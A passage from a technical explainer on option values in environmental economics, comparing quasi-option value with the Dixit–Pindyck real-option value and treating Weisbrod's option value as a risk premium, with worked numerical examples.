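This second component, the pure postponement value, is often negative because delay without new information is often a loss. Traeger notes that for this reason it isn't an option value. An option can't have a negative value, because its owner is free to ignore it, but the pure postponement value is what the developer would get from being obliged to delay.

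The formula assumes that waiting for the news beats acting now and that acting now beats never acting, and it can fail when either condition doesn't hold. For example, with an immediate benefit of 45 it gives 40 − 45 = −5, although the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero. Mensink and Requate also use "NPV" for the larger of A and N, while most economists use it for A − N. If a valley is worth 100 left alone and 80 with a dam, the dam's net present value is −20 by the usual definition and 100 by theirs. This doesn't affect their argument, but a reader who uses their formulas in an ordinary cost-benefit study will get wrong results.

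*Resource and Energy Economics*, which had carried Fisher's article, published the note in 2005. Fisher replied on the following page, in *Investment under uncertainty and option value in environmental economics* (2005). According to the 2015 finance paper, he conceded that the two values are equal only in special cases. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, a long survey by Mäler and Fisher, covers the Dixit–Pindyck theory in a separate section and calls it "a somewhat different approach" in the introduction.

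### When the two figures agree

Before the journal had printed the exchange, Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004) tried to reconcile the two sides in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* They thought each side had considered only one kind of case. Mensink and Requate had assumed an investor who would act at once if no news were coming, while Fisher, on a charitable reading, had assumed a planner who would wait either way. For such a planner, P is at least as large as A, and Fisher's cancellation is correct.

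They concluded that the two values are equivalent whenever the decision-maker would wait both with and without news. The body of their paper also requires the baseline for not acting now to equal P, but their closing paragraph omits this condition. Setting the baseline to P is the replacement Fisher made, and it is the point in dispute. A developer who loses 10 by releasing early would wait with or without news, and so meets the closing paragraph's condition, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is 50 and the quasi-option value is 40.

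If N keeps its proper meaning and waiting for the news is best, the Dixit–Pindyck value is L − max(A, N) and quasi-option value is L − P. They are equal exactly when P = max(A, N), which can happen in two ways.

The two option values are equal when the project looks bad on average both now and later. If the bad outcome in the running example has a probability of 0.3, releasing now is worth −30, and a developer who expects no news would hold back in both periods. P and N are then both zero, L is 70, and both option values are 70. In the 2015 finance paper, the two values also agree for the factory if it costs 2,200 dollars. Building is then worth zero on average, this year or next, and the chance to build after seeing the price is worth 500 dollars on either definition. The now-or-never rule already gives no reason to act today, so that decision doesn't require an option value, though the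 value would still matter to a firm about to give up the site for good.

The other way is for delay to cost nothing, so that P equals A. In the running example, this happens if early release brings no immediate benefit or cost, and both values are then 40. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* calls this knife-edge case odd, because most real projects would earn something during the delay. Its exceptions include timber, which keeps growing while the owner decides whether to fell it.

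So Mensink and Requate were right that the two option values are not equivalent. The formulas give the same answer under some conditions, but those conditions fail for projects that look profitable today and might look better or worse tomorrow.

### Traeger's relation and the two decision rules

Traeger removed the assumptions behind Mensink and Requate's formula. He first published the result as a working paper and then in a journal, as *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014). His starting point is the gain from waiting for news rather than acting, with N added and subtracted:

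$$L - A = (L - P) + (P - N) - (A - N) = \text{QOV} + \text{SOV} - \text{NPV}.$$

Acting now is strictly best exactly when this is negative. His rule for users of quasi-option value follows at once. Act now only if

$$\text{NPV} > \text{QOV} + \text{SOV}.$$

In the running example, the net present value is 70. Quasi-option value is 40, and simple option value, the gain from being free to act later even without news, is 50. The two option values add up to 90, which is more than 70, so the developer waits. If the immediate benefit were 45, the net present value would be 95 and the developer would release.

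Comparing the net present value with quasi-option value alone leaves out simple option value and can lead to the wrong decision. In the running example, 70 exceeds 40, so the developer releases the technology by mistake. For the factory, 600 exceeds 227, so the firm builds a year too soon. Both comparisons treat a project that isn't taken today as lost, when it is only delayed. The shadow tax of 40 in the previous section was the right size because the planner who paid it was comparing A with P, and so had already counted the simple option value of 50.

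Waiting is better whenever net present value is below quasi-option value, because simple option value is never negative. If net present value is above quasi-option value, we also need to calculate simple option value to decide whether to wait.

The relation between the two option values needs a little more notation. Write $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and zero, and $[x]_-$ for the smaller. Then

$$\text{DPOV} = \text{QOV} + \text{SOV} - [\text{NPV}]_+ - [L - A]_-.$$

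Quasi-option value and simple option value add up to L − N, the full advantage of waiting for news over never acting. The formula subtracts the net present value from this sum, but only if that value is positive, because a developer who would refuse the project in a now-or-never choice gives up nothing by waiting. The last term matters only when acting now is better than waiting. The first three terms then add up to a negative number, and the last one raises the total to zero, since nobody has to use an option to wait. With an immediate benefit of 45, the sum is 40 + 50 − 95 + 5 = 0.

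Traeger shows how bad projects are treated using an investment that costs 1 and pays either 1.5 or nothing, with equal odds. Its net present value is −0.25. If a gain one period later counts for 0.9 of a gain today, waiting to see which outcome holds is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225, which is 0.475 better than investing now. The Dixit–Pindyck value excludes the 0.25 that an investor could have gained simply by rejecting the project, which leaves 0.225. Traeger describes this as the "collectible" value of postponement. Quasi-option value is also 0.225, because an investor who expected no news would never invest.

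If the good outcome pays 4 instead, the project has a net present value of 1, and the decision to wait now depends on the weight given to the later period. With the same weight of 0.9, simple option value is 0.9 and quasi-option value is 0.45. Their sum, 1.35, exceeds the net present value by 0.35, so the investor should wait, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.35. For a less patient investor with a weight of 0.6, simple option value is 0.6 and quasi-option value is 0.3. Their sum is only 0.9, so investing at once is better. Quasi-option value is positive for every weight above zero, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive only for weights above two thirds, where waiting is better than investing at once.

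His shorter rule for users of the Dixit–Pindyck value is to postpone if the value is positive, and to act now if it is zero and the net present value is positive. If the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero and the net present value is zero or negative, there is no reason ever to act, because no news that might arrive would make the project worth having. A Dixit–Pindyck value of zero is therefore not enough to justify going ahead, since a technology that does harm in every possible state of the world also has a value of zero.

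Traeger thinks the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably more convenient than quasi-option value for making a decision. He prefers to explain the decision with quasi-option value and simple option value together, because they separate the gain due to learning from the gain or loss due to delay alone.

### The same values as financial options

The 2015 finance paper criticizes quasi-option value more harshly. It bases this criticism on a translation that also helps explain why the two figures behave so differently.

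A call option is a right to buy something at a fixed price. An American call can be used at any time up to its expiry, while a European call can be used only on the expiry date. The firm in the factory example holds an American call, because it may pay 1,600 for the factory this year or next. The call is worth 773, which is max(A, L). If the firm had to use the call at once or let it lapse, the call would be worth 600, its intrinsic value. The remaining 173 is its time value, which is another name for the Dixit–Pindyck value.

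The phrase "option value" can therefore confuse even people who have read only Dixit and Pindyck, because the firm's option is worth 773 while its "option value" is 173.

Quasi-option value equals the value of a call or a put, whichever is smaller. A put is a right to sell at a fixed price. Suppose the firm had the right to sell a factory next year for 1,600. It would sell only if the price of widgets fell to 100, which would make the factory worth 1,100. That gain of 500, at even odds and a year away, is worth 227 today. The call that the firm could use only next year is worth 773, so quasi-option value is 227. In the running example, the call is worth 90 and the put is worth 0.1 × 400 = 40, so quasi-option value is 40.

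Traders call this kind of contract a dealer's choice option, because the seller decides whether the buyer gets a call or a put. It is worth most when nobody can tell which will turn out better to hold. This is why quasi-option value in the running example peaked where an uninformed developer was indifferent between releasing and holding back.

*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* objects that this calculation involves an investment nobody is considering, and that the result ignores the profit available today. If widgets sold for 400 this year and everything else stayed the same, building now would be worth 800 and the firm should go ahead, but the quasi-option value would still be 227. The paper adds that quasi-option value needs a fixed date by which the news arrives, and many environmental choices have no final date. It concludes that simple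 option value has to be added to quasi-option value before anyone can decide, and that the sum is just the value of the European call, L, which the firm could have calculated directly.

This seems right as advice on whether to invest today, but it is weaker as an argument against the concept. Someone who has already agreed to wait, or is legally required to, has no use for a figure that depends on today's forgone profit. They need to know the value of the news, which is 227.

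The paper also wrongly rejects Hanemann's result that quasi-option value is never below the value of information. It treats his value of information as the Dixit–Pindyck value and finds cases in which the Dixit–Pindyck value exceeds quasi-option value. But Hanemann measured the value of information against the best choice without news, max(A, P), whereas the Dixit–Pindyck baseline is max(A, N). When early release costs 10, the value of information and quasi-option value are both 40, so his bound holds, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is 50.

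### Slips in the definitions

Fisher was not the only one to merge the two concepts. According to *A comment on "An arbitrage-free approach to quasi-option value"*, Coggins and Ramezani's 1998 article on quasi-option value took it to be identical to Dixit and Pindyck's real option value. The comment argues that their results confirmed what real options theory already contained.

The confusion has also continued since the dispute ended. The chapter on quasi-option value in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2018) cites Traeger on the distinction between the two concepts, and a note correctly summarizes how they differ. A few paragraphs later, the text refers to "the QOV = real OV concept". The chapter settles on a definition, the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, which is L − max(A, N) in the notation used here. It concludes that quasi-option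 value was eventually "recognised as being the same as the financial literature's OV".

With that definition the conclusion is almost true, because the chapter has given the name of one concept to the formula of the other. Its worked example shows how much this matters. A forest yields 20 if it stands in the first period. In the second it yields 300 with probability 0.4 or 40 with probability 0.6. Farming the land yields 60 in the first period and 120 in the second. So

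A = 60 + 120 = 180,

N = 20 + 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 40 = 164,

L = 20 + 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 120 = 212.

A planner who waits but learns nothing would keep the forest, because in the second period the forest yields 144 on average and farming yields 120. P is therefore 164 as well. Quasi-option value is 212 − 164 = 48, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 212 − 180 = 32.

The chapter comes close to the right answer. It derives an expression for the gain from switching to farming when the forest proves to be worth little, here 0.6 × (120 − 40) = 48, and notes that some analyses call this quasi-option value. It then uses a different definition, which it describes as more precise and which gives 32.

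An arithmetic error adds to the difficulty. The chapter gives 232 for the value of waiting and 172 for the value of permanent preservation, but the correct figures are 212 and 164. It counts the first-period 20 at the start of each sum and again in some of the second-period amounts. Waiting is still the best choice and development still comes second, but using the printed numbers in the chapter's formula gives 52 instead of 32.

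Under this definition, the option value can also be negative, because A is subtracted from L even when acting now is better than waiting. With an immediate benefit of 45 in the running example, the result is 90 − 95 = −5. The true Dixit–Pindyck value can't be negative, and neither can quasi-option value. The −5 is L − A, the quantity that had led Freeman to report negative quasi-option values thirty years earlier.

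An analyst can also keep the two values apart and write both formulas correctly, but still misdescribe P. It is easily mistaken for the value of abandoning the project now, which is N, when it is the value of postponing the project and possibly carrying it out later. Anyone who followed the mistaken description instead of the formula would calculate L − N, which gives 773 instead of 227 for the factory and 90 instead of 40 for the running example.

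The two readings agree when the project isn't worth doing later without news, as with the OECD's forest. When it is worth doing later, the wrong baseline makes the shadow tax too large. Suppose the immediate benefit is 45, so that release is worth 95 and is the right choice. A tax of 40 lowers that to 55, which is still above the 50 from waiting without news, so the developer releases. A tax of 90 lowers it to 5, which is below 50, so the developer waits even though waiting gains nothing.

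## Option value as a risk premium

Weisbrod's option value is the option price, the most a person would pay in advance to keep a good available, minus the expected consumer surplus. It is zero for someone who cares only about expected amounts, because an extra dollar gives that person the same added utility whatever happens. Quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value can both be positive for the same person. For anyone else, the option price and the expected surplus can differ, and economists argued for years about which is larger.

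### The dispute over the sign

Weisbrod imagined a privately owned park with giant sequoias, whose owner charges each visitor as much as the visit is worth to them and still can't cover the costs. Closing the park may still be inefficient, because people who might visit someday would pay something to keep it open, and the owner can't collect this at the gate from those who never come.

*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) traces the debate over Weisbrod's option value. Long objected in 1967 that option value was "the unrecognized son of that old goat, consumer's surplus", and that analysts should use it instead of consumer's surplus, not add it on top. Lindsay defended Weisbrod by comparing the payment for an option to an insurance premium, since the buyer wants to avoid the risk that the good will be unavailable when needed.

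In 1971, two articles applied expected utility to the question and reached opposite conclusions. Byerlee concluded that risk-averse people would discount an uncertain gain and so pay less than the expected surplus. Cicchetti and Freeman concluded that they would pay more, which would make option value always a positive premium for risk aversion. If Cicchetti and Freeman were right, cost-benefit studies that used expected surplus always undervalued preservation, and the error was worst for places that many people might visit but that any one person was unlikely to visit.

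### One park and two possible visitors

Both conclusions follow from the same utility function. Suppose Ana and Ben each have wealth of 100, and the utility of wealth is its square root. Each has a one-half probability of wanting the park, which would then be worth 36 to them. Each therefore has an expected surplus of 18.

Ana may develop a lung condition. If she does, the air in the park will keep her well, but without the park she will have to spend 36 on treatment, which cuts her effective wealth from 100 to 64. Her expected utility without the park is

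0.5 × √64 + 0.5 × √100 = 9.

With the park she has 100 whether or not she falls ill. She would therefore pay up to 19 for it, which would leave her with a certain wealth of 81 and a utility of 9. This 19 is her option price, and her option value is +1.

Ben may take up birdwatching. If he does, having the park will be as good as 36 of extra wealth, which raises his effective wealth from 100 to 136. If the park closes, he will be no worse off as a birdwatcher than he would have been without the hobby, so his utility without the park is 10 in either case. His option price solves

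0.5 × √(136 − OP) + 0.5 × √(100 − OP) = 10,

which gives 17.19. His option value is −0.81.

Ana is buying insurance, because her payment removes a risk she would otherwise face. Ben is closer to buying a lottery ticket, because he pays for certain and may get nothing in return. They are equally risk-averse, which makes Ana willing to pay more than the average benefit and Ben less. With linear utility, both would pay exactly 18 and both option values would be zero.

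The difference would also affect how the owner charges for visits. An owner who could charge the full worth of each visit would expect to collect 18 at the gate from either of them. A pass sold in advance would bring in 19 from Ana but only 17.19 from Ben. The owner can't collect both amounts from the same person, because nobody would pay for a pass that gave only the right to come back and pay the full 36.

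Ana's positive option value also depends on what other protection she can buy. If an insurer offered her 36 in case of illness for a fair premium of 18, she could have 82 for certain without the park. She would then pay only 18 for the park, and her option value would disappear.

### Why the 1971 results differed

Byerlee's model treats everyone like Ben. It assigns a person without access to the good the same utility whether or not they want it. Reiling and Anderson thought this unreasonable, since going without something one wants should be worse than not wanting it.

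In Cicchetti and Freeman's model, everyone is like Ana. Anderson (1980), in *A Note on Option Value and the Expected Value of Consumer's Surplus*, traced their result to two assumptions in the longer version of their work. The first is that a person has the same income whatever happens. The second is that, when the good is available, this income gives the same utility whether or not the person wants the good. Reiling and Anderson called the second assumption "a giant leap of faith". Together, these assumptions mean that buying the option guarantees a fixed level of utility, just as paying 19 leaves Ana with 81 for certain. Anderson considered the proof correct but of limited use, because few real investments offer such a guarantee.

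Schmalensee had already shown in 1972 that the sign can go either way without assumptions of this kind. The argument is short. Let $U_i(w)$ be the utility of wealth $w$ in state $i$ when the park is available, and let $\pi_i$ be the probability of that state. Let $Y$ be the person's wealth, $S_i$ the surplus in state $i$ and OP the option price. Paying the option price in every state and paying each state's surplus both leave the person exactly as well off, on average, as having no park:

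$$\sum_i \pi_i U_i(Y-\text{OP}) = \sum_i \pi_i U_i(Y-S_i).$$

A risk-averse person's utility curve is concave, so it never rises above a line that touches it. Using the line that touches it at $Y-\text{OP}$ and averaging over the states gives

$$0 \le \sum_i \pi_i\, U_i'(Y-\text{OP})\,(\text{OP}-S_i),$$

where $U_i'$ is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of wealth. If marginal utility at that point is the same in every state, it cancels, and the option price is at least the expected surplus. This is Ana's case, since she has 81 after paying, ill or well.

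The tangent to the curve at $Y-S_i$ gives the opposite result. If marginal utility is the same in every state after the person pays that state's surplus, the option price is at most the expected surplus. This is Ben's case, since paying 36 only if he becomes a birdwatcher leaves his effective wealth at 100 either way. When neither condition holds, risk aversion alone does not determine the sign of option value.

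### The size of the premium and the effect of income

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, gives an approximation that splits option value into two parts when income is certain:

$$\text{OV} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S_i,U_i')}{E[U_i']} + \tfrac12 R\operatorname{Var}(S_i).$$

$R$ is absolute risk aversion, which measures how quickly marginal utility falls as wealth rises. The variance term is the premium for avoiding uncertainty about the surplus. The covariance term is positive if the good is worth most when an extra dollar matters most, and negative if it is worth most when an extra dollar matters least. Evaluated after each person pays the option price, Ana's variance term is 1 and her covariance term is zero. Ben's terms are 0.84 and −1.62, which total −0.78, close to the exact value of −0.81.

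Mäler expects the covariance term to be negligible when the good takes up a small share of a person's budget, which would leave a positive option value. Ben is a counterexample at any scale. If the park were worth only 3.6 to each visitor, Ana's option value would be about +0.008 and Ben's about −0.008. The variance and covariance terms both shrink with the square of the stakes, so the covariance doesn't become relatively negligible. At this scale, option value is less than half a per cent of the expected surplus, so its sign hardly matters.

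Uncertain income can affect option value more than either term. Suppose Ana's wealth will be 80 or 120, with equal odds, and her lungs will trouble her only if she is poor. Her option value rises from 1 to about 3.4, because the park protects her when she can least afford treatment. If her lungs will trouble her only if she is rich, her option value is about −1.2. Mäler includes a term for the covariance between income and surplus but prints it with the wrong sign, although the expansion behind the formula gives the right one. The printed sign would make Ana's option value negative in the first case and positive in the second.

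The risk can also be smaller for society than for one person. Arrow and Lind showed in 1970 that the cost of bearing a public project's risk falls towards zero as more people share it. This applies to a dam whose profits and losses the treasury spreads over all taxpayers. As Mäler points out, it doesn't apply to a pure public good, where each person's benefit stays the same however many others use it. A thousand people like Ana would together pay 19,000 for a park with an expected surplus of 18,000.

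### Uncertain supply and the choice of measure

So far the uncertainty has been about whether people will want the good. Graham-Tomasi and Myers (1989), in *On Supply Side Option Value*, credit Richard Bishop with finding in 1982 that option value is positive in a case where the uncertainty is about supply. In that case, people are sure to want the good, and the project guarantees a supply they might otherwise lose. Ana's numbers fit this case if we suppose that she is already ill and the park has an even chance of closing. Bishop's result is an exception to the rule that the sign of option value is indeterminate, although his article also reviewed the work that had established the rule.

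Freeman answered that Bishop had covered only one kind of uncertain supply. If the present situation is certain but the project's result is not, the sign of option value is again indeterminate. Graham-Tomasi and Myers show that the sign depends partly on the question people answer. Ben would pay at most 17.19 to have the park, while the compensation that would make him just as well off without it is 17.31. When the uncertainty comes only from the project, income is certain and preferences do not change, the compensation can't exceed its expected value, but the most people would pay can be higher or lower than the expected surplus.

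An analyst still has to decide which figure to enter in a cost-benefit study. Schmalensee recommended expected surplus because it could be either too high or too low, and he saw no practical way to do better. Bohm agreed in 1975 that the error could go in either direction but preferred the option price. An analyst can at least try to estimate the option price by selling rights of access or interviewing people, whereas expected surplus also requires the probability that each person will want the good.

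Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *A Time-Sequenced Approach to the Analysis of Option Value*, also takes the option price as the right measure, since governments can't set each person's compensation after the uncertainty is resolved and people can't buy insurance against every outcome. Knowing the sign of option value would still be useful because surveys of option prices are expensive. If option value were known to be positive, a project that passed on expected surplus would also pass on the option price. Graham-Tomasi and Myers add that analysts can't assume a bias of unknown direction will average out over many projects, because such a bias is not random.

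This seems to favour Bohm. When a survey has produced a reliable option price, there is no reason to calculate option value, and adding it to the option price would count the risk premium twice.

### Two separate conditions

Quasi-option value requires information that could change a later decision, but it doesn't require risk aversion. Weisbrod's option value doesn't require that information. In the example, Ana will find out whether she is ill, but nobody can then reconsider whether to close the park, so her discovery has no quasi-option value. The table shows each combination of the two conditions. "Risk-neutral" means that an extra dollar has the same utility in every state.

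| | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| No learning before the later choice | Both values are zero | Quasi-option value is zero; Weisbrod's can have either sign |
| Learning before the later choice | Quasi-option value is zero or positive; Weisbrod's is zero | Quasi-option value is zero or positive; Weisbrod's can have either sign |

The original running example, with its quasi-option value of 40, is in the bottom left cell, and Ana and Ben are in the top right. The bottom right cell combines risk aversion and learning. Their effects can't be calculated separately and added, because learning changes the amount of risk.

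### The running example with risk aversion

Suppose the developer starts the second period with wealth of 500 and has square-root utility. A release then leaves the developer with 600 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1.

Without news, the expected utility of releasing in the second period is

0.9 × √600 + 0.1 × √100 = 23.05.

A certain wealth of 531.1 gives the same utility. The certainty equivalent of the gain is therefore 31.1, which is still better than holding back for 0. With news, the developer releases only in the good case and keeps the 500 in the bad one:

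0.9 × √600 + 0.1 × √500 = 24.28.

This is as good as a certain wealth of 589.6, a gain of 89.6.

| Waiting | Expected gain | Certainty-equivalent gain | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without news | 50 | 31.1 | 18.9 |
| With news | 90 | 89.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of the news | 40 | 58.5 | – |

The news is worth 58.5 to this developer, against 40 to a risk-neutral one. The difference is 18.5 because learning reduces the risk premium from 18.9 to 0.4. Some premium remains because the developer still doesn't know whether the gain of 100 will come.

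An analyst who calculated the 58.5 and then added a premium of 18.9 for the danger of an uninformed release would get 77.4 and count the same risk twice. Starting from the risk-neutral 40, adding 18.9 and subtracting 0.4 would be correct, but it gives the same 58.5.

The same figure, 58.5, is the right shadow tax on releasing now. Suppose that the immediate benefit of 20 counts at face value and doesn't add to the 500. Releasing now is then worth 20 + 31.1 = 51.1 and waiting for news is worth 89.6, so waiting is better by 38.5. An uninformed planner compares 51.1 with 31.1 and prefers releasing now by 20, so it takes a tax of 20 + 38.5 = 58.5 to give waiting the correct margin. An uninformed planner who also ignores risk compares 70 with 50 and needs the same tax, because releasing now and releasing later without news carry the same second-period risk and the risk premium cancels from the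 comparison.

The extra 18.5 is much like Ana's option value. The news is worth 400 in the bad case and nothing in the good one, so its expected surplus is 40. The developer would pay at most about 58.45 for the news out of second-period wealth. This is slightly less than the difference between the certainty equivalents, because paying leaves the developer with less wealth. The payment exceeds 40 because the news insures against a large loss.

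This insurance is worth more to a poorer developer. With starting wealth of 400, a bad release would leave the developer with nothing. An uninformed release would then be worth only 5, and the value of the news would rise to 84.5.

But risk aversion can also reduce quasi-option value. If the bad outcome has a probability of 0.3, the news is worth 70 to a risk-neutral developer but only 69.0 to the risk-averse one with wealth of 500. Without the news, the developer would hold back and face no risk, whereas waiting for it brings an uncertain gain. Like Ben, the developer is offered a chance to gain rather than protection against a loss. So an analyst can't assume that the risk-neutral figure is a lower bound.

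### When learning does not make a planner more cautious

In the running example, risk aversion changes the value of the news but can't make that news a reason to release sooner. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves this for any utility function when the choice is all or nothing and acting now also fixes the later action.

A planner who can choose how much to do may find news useful at every level of present action, so the choice depends on whether news raises the value of one more unit of restraint. Let $x_1$ be the amount of restraint in the first period, $p$ the planner's later beliefs about the state of the world, and $J(x_1,p)$ the best expected utility the planner can then achieve. Epstein compares signals using David Blackwell's definition, under which one signal is more informative than another if every decision-maker would do at least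 as well with it.

His theorem concerns the slope $\partial J/\partial x_1$, the later value of a little more restraint now. A better signal spreads the planner's later beliefs further apart without changing their average, which raises the average of a convex function and lowers that of a concave one. So if the slope is convex in beliefs, better information leads to at least as much restraint, and if it is concave, to at most as much. If it is neither, the effect depends on the signal.

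Epstein's example of land that a planner can pave but not restore meets the condition for more restraint. Leaving an extra hectare as farmland has marginal value later only if the planner then wants to keep at least that much farmland, and otherwise adds nothing at the margin. The hectare's later marginal value is therefore the larger of zero and an expression linear in beliefs, which makes that value convex in beliefs. A planner who expects better information therefore paves no more land now than one who expects worse information, even if both are risk-averse.

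The result is less certain when acting now also reduces later wealth, as Epstein shows for saving. Money spent today is gone, so consumption is irreversible, but the prospect of better information doesn't always lead people to save more.

Whether the prospect of better information makes a planner save more depends on the planner's utility function. Suppose a planner leaves some wealth for the next period, and better information will let the planner multiply that wealth by 1.44 half the time and leave it unchanged otherwise. With square-root utility, this prospect makes an extra unit of saved wealth worth 10 per cent more, because the average of 1 and √1.44 is 1.1, so the planner saves more. If utility is −1/wealth, the extra unit is worth 15 per cent less, because the average of 1 and 1/1.44 is about 0.85. This planner expects to be richer and to value extra wealth much less, and so consumes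 more now. With logarithmic utility, the higher return on saving and the lower value of extra wealth cancel, so saving does not change.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find the same division in a model of a substance that may prove toxic. They wanted to know when economics supports the precautionary principle, which they take to mean that uncertainty about a future risk calls for stronger prevention now, even though better information is on the way. People consume $c_1$ of the substance today and $c_2$ later. A fraction $\delta$ of today's consumption remains harmful, and the damage per unit is an unknown $x$. Before choosing $c_2$, society receives a signal $y$ about $x$:

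$$\max_{c_1}\; u(c_1) + E_y\Big[\max_{c_2}\; E\big[v\big(c_2 - x(\delta c_1+c_2)\big)\,\big|\,y\big]\Big].$$

Their exact results depend on the second-period utility function $v$. Consider first the family

$$v(w)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\eta+\frac{w}{\gamma}\right)^{1-\gamma},$$

for which absolute risk tolerance, the inverse of absolute risk aversion, is linear in $w$. Within this family, and with no limit on how far society can reverse its consumption, better information reduces present consumption if and only if $0<\gamma<1$. It increases present consumption if $\gamma>1$ or $\gamma<0$. At the logarithmic limit, $\gamma=1$, it has no effect. When $\eta=0$, $\gamma$ is relative risk aversion, so learning supports precaution only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Square-root utility has a value of one half and meets the condition. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative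 risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so the condition is far from certain to hold.

For utility functions outside this family, no general answer covers every possible risk and signal. There is an exact condition, however, if the risk is small or if $x$ has only two possible values. Better information then reduces present consumption if and only if

$$P(w)\ge 2A(w)\quad\text{for all } w,$$

where $A=-v''/v'$ is absolute risk aversion and $P=-v'''/v''$ is absolute prudence. Prudence measures how strongly a future risk makes someone save. If the inequality is reversed for all $w$, better information increases present consumption.

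The inequality compares two opposing effects. Better information lets society use the substance more efficiently later, so society expects to be richer and has less reason to limit consumption today. The strength of this wealth effect depends on $A$. But later consumption will also vary more, because society will respond to the information, and a prudent society consumes less now as a precaution. The strength of this precautionary effect depends on $P$. Prudence alone does not guarantee that the inequality holds, and neither does risk aversion that falls with wealth, which requires only $P\ge A$.

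Irreversibility is another reason for caution. Gollier and colleagues represent it by requiring $c_2\ge 0$, so that society can't remove the substance faster than it decays. With this constraint, $P\ge 2A$ for all $w$ is sufficient for better information to reduce present consumption if the utility function belongs to the family above, if the risk is small, or if $x$ has two possible values. In their simulation with square-root utility and this constraint, present consumption falls from 10 to less than 2 as the signal improves. With $\gamma=2$, the two effects work against each other, and a slight improvement in the signal reduces present consumption at one level of information but increases it at a higher level.

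Economic models of climate change often use logarithmic utility. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this choice of utility function may be why several of those models found that learning made little difference to present policy.

A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argues that the prospect of learning favours flexibility whenever flexibility increases the value of information, which covers more cases than economists had recognized. But it finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. In the standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion, $\gamma$ determines both this unwillingness and risk aversion. A planner with a high $\gamma$ therefore dislikes risk more than the planner with square-root utility, but may still respond to the prospect of better science by doing less about the danger today.

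## When quasi-option value may be added to a cost-benefit sum

Fisher and Hanemann accepted Freeman's point that quasi-option value is a result of a sound decision analysis, not an input to it. They added that many analyses fall short because analysts commonly replace uncertain quantities with their averages, even when a later decision can wait for new information. In those cases, quasi-option value measures the correction needed.

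Whether to add it therefore depends on what the calculation already contains.

### Four comparisons

In the running example, A is 70, N is 0, P is 50, L is 90 and quasi-option value is 40. These figures give an analyst at least four ways to compare waiting with releasing now.

| Comparison | Waiting | Releasing now | Advice | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P with A − QOV | 50 | 30 | wait, by 20 | correct |
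| L with A | 90 | 70 | wait, by 20 | correct |
| L with A − QOV | 90 | 30 | wait, by 60 | counts learning twice |
| N with A − QOV | 0 | 30 | release, by 30 | omits simple option value |

Waiting is actually better by 20. P leaves out the value of learning, so an analyst who starts from P has to count the 40 once, either as the shadow tax on release or as an equal subsidy to waiting. L needs no correction because it is already calculated on the assumption that the developer will release the technology only after good news.

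Comparing L with A − QOV counts the quasi-option value of 40 twice, because L already includes it. A report could make this mistake if it uses a decision tree in which the developer chooses after hearing the news, and then lists the loss of quasi-option value among the costs of going ahead. In the running example the advice is still right, but the margin is three times too large. If the immediate benefit were 60, however, releasing now would be worth 110 and waiting would be worth 90. The analyst would subtract 40 from the 110 and recommend waiting, losing the developer 20. The developer should release whenever the immediate benefit is above 40, but an analyst who double counts would recommend it only above 80.

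Comparing N with A − QOV has the opposite fault. It corrects for the missing news but omits the simple option value of 50. Traeger's rule therefore compares the net present value with the sum of both option values.

Adding only quasi-option value to N can be worse than ignoring the news. The project should be released only when the immediate benefit is above 40. An analyst who adds only quasi-option value to N will recommend release whenever the benefit is above −10. An analyst who ignores the news but knows that the project can wait will compare A with P and recommend release only when the benefit is above zero, which is closer to the right threshold.

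Quasi-option value can safely be added to N only if a planner who expected no news would never act, because P and N are then equal. The OECD's forest example meets this condition, so adding its quasi-option value of 48 to the 164 from permanent preservation gives the right value for waiting, 212. But suppose farming would yield 190 in the second period instead of 120. Immediate farming is then worth 250 and waiting for news 254, so waiting is slightly better. Permanent preservation is still worth 164, but quasi-option value is now 44. Their sum is 208, so an analyst who used it would clear the forest. The sum omits the simple option value of 46, which arises because a planner without news would now farm the land later.

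Subtracting the Dixit–Pindyck value from the net present value is also a mistake, because the Dixit–Pindyck value already includes the comparison between waiting and acting. In the running example, subtracting 20 from the net present value of 70 leaves 50, which seems to favour release. For the widget factory, 600 − 173 leaves 427, and the firm builds a year too soon.

Even the correct adjustment to P saves work only if the analyst can get quasi-option value without first calculating L, for example from a survey or an estimate for a similar site.

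### Total economic value

Environmental economists often add up several kinds of value that a place has and call the sum its total economic value. Use value comes from activities such as fishing and visiting. Existence value comes from knowing that the place is there, even for people who will never see it. Livermore gives the example of a private owner of the Grand Canyon who charges every visitor the most they would pay. The entrance fees would still be less than the canyon's whole value to society. Many lists also include Weisbrod's option value, for people who are unsure whether they will want to visit.

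Quasi-option value is often listed among the values people attach to a change in a resource. The OECD manual says that this is wrong, and quotes the 2013 edition of *The Measurement of Environmental and Resource Values*, a textbook by Freeman and colleagues. The textbook says that quasi-option value isn't one of these values, and that analysts couldn't estimate it separately even if they knew everyone's preferences. It is the benefit of a better way of making decisions, and measuring it requires comparing two strategies, one of which makes the best use of later information.

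In the running example, keeping the technology on the shelf yields 0 in both periods, whatever the truth turns out to be. It still has a quasi-option value of 40, because the developer may learn something about releasing the technology. If a bad release would lose 200 instead of 400, the quasi-option value would fall to 20, although keeping the technology on the shelf would still yield 0. Similarly, the quasi-option value of leaving a wetland alone can differ between two identical wetlands, because it depends partly on what an airport built there would earn and on whether anyone is studying the question.

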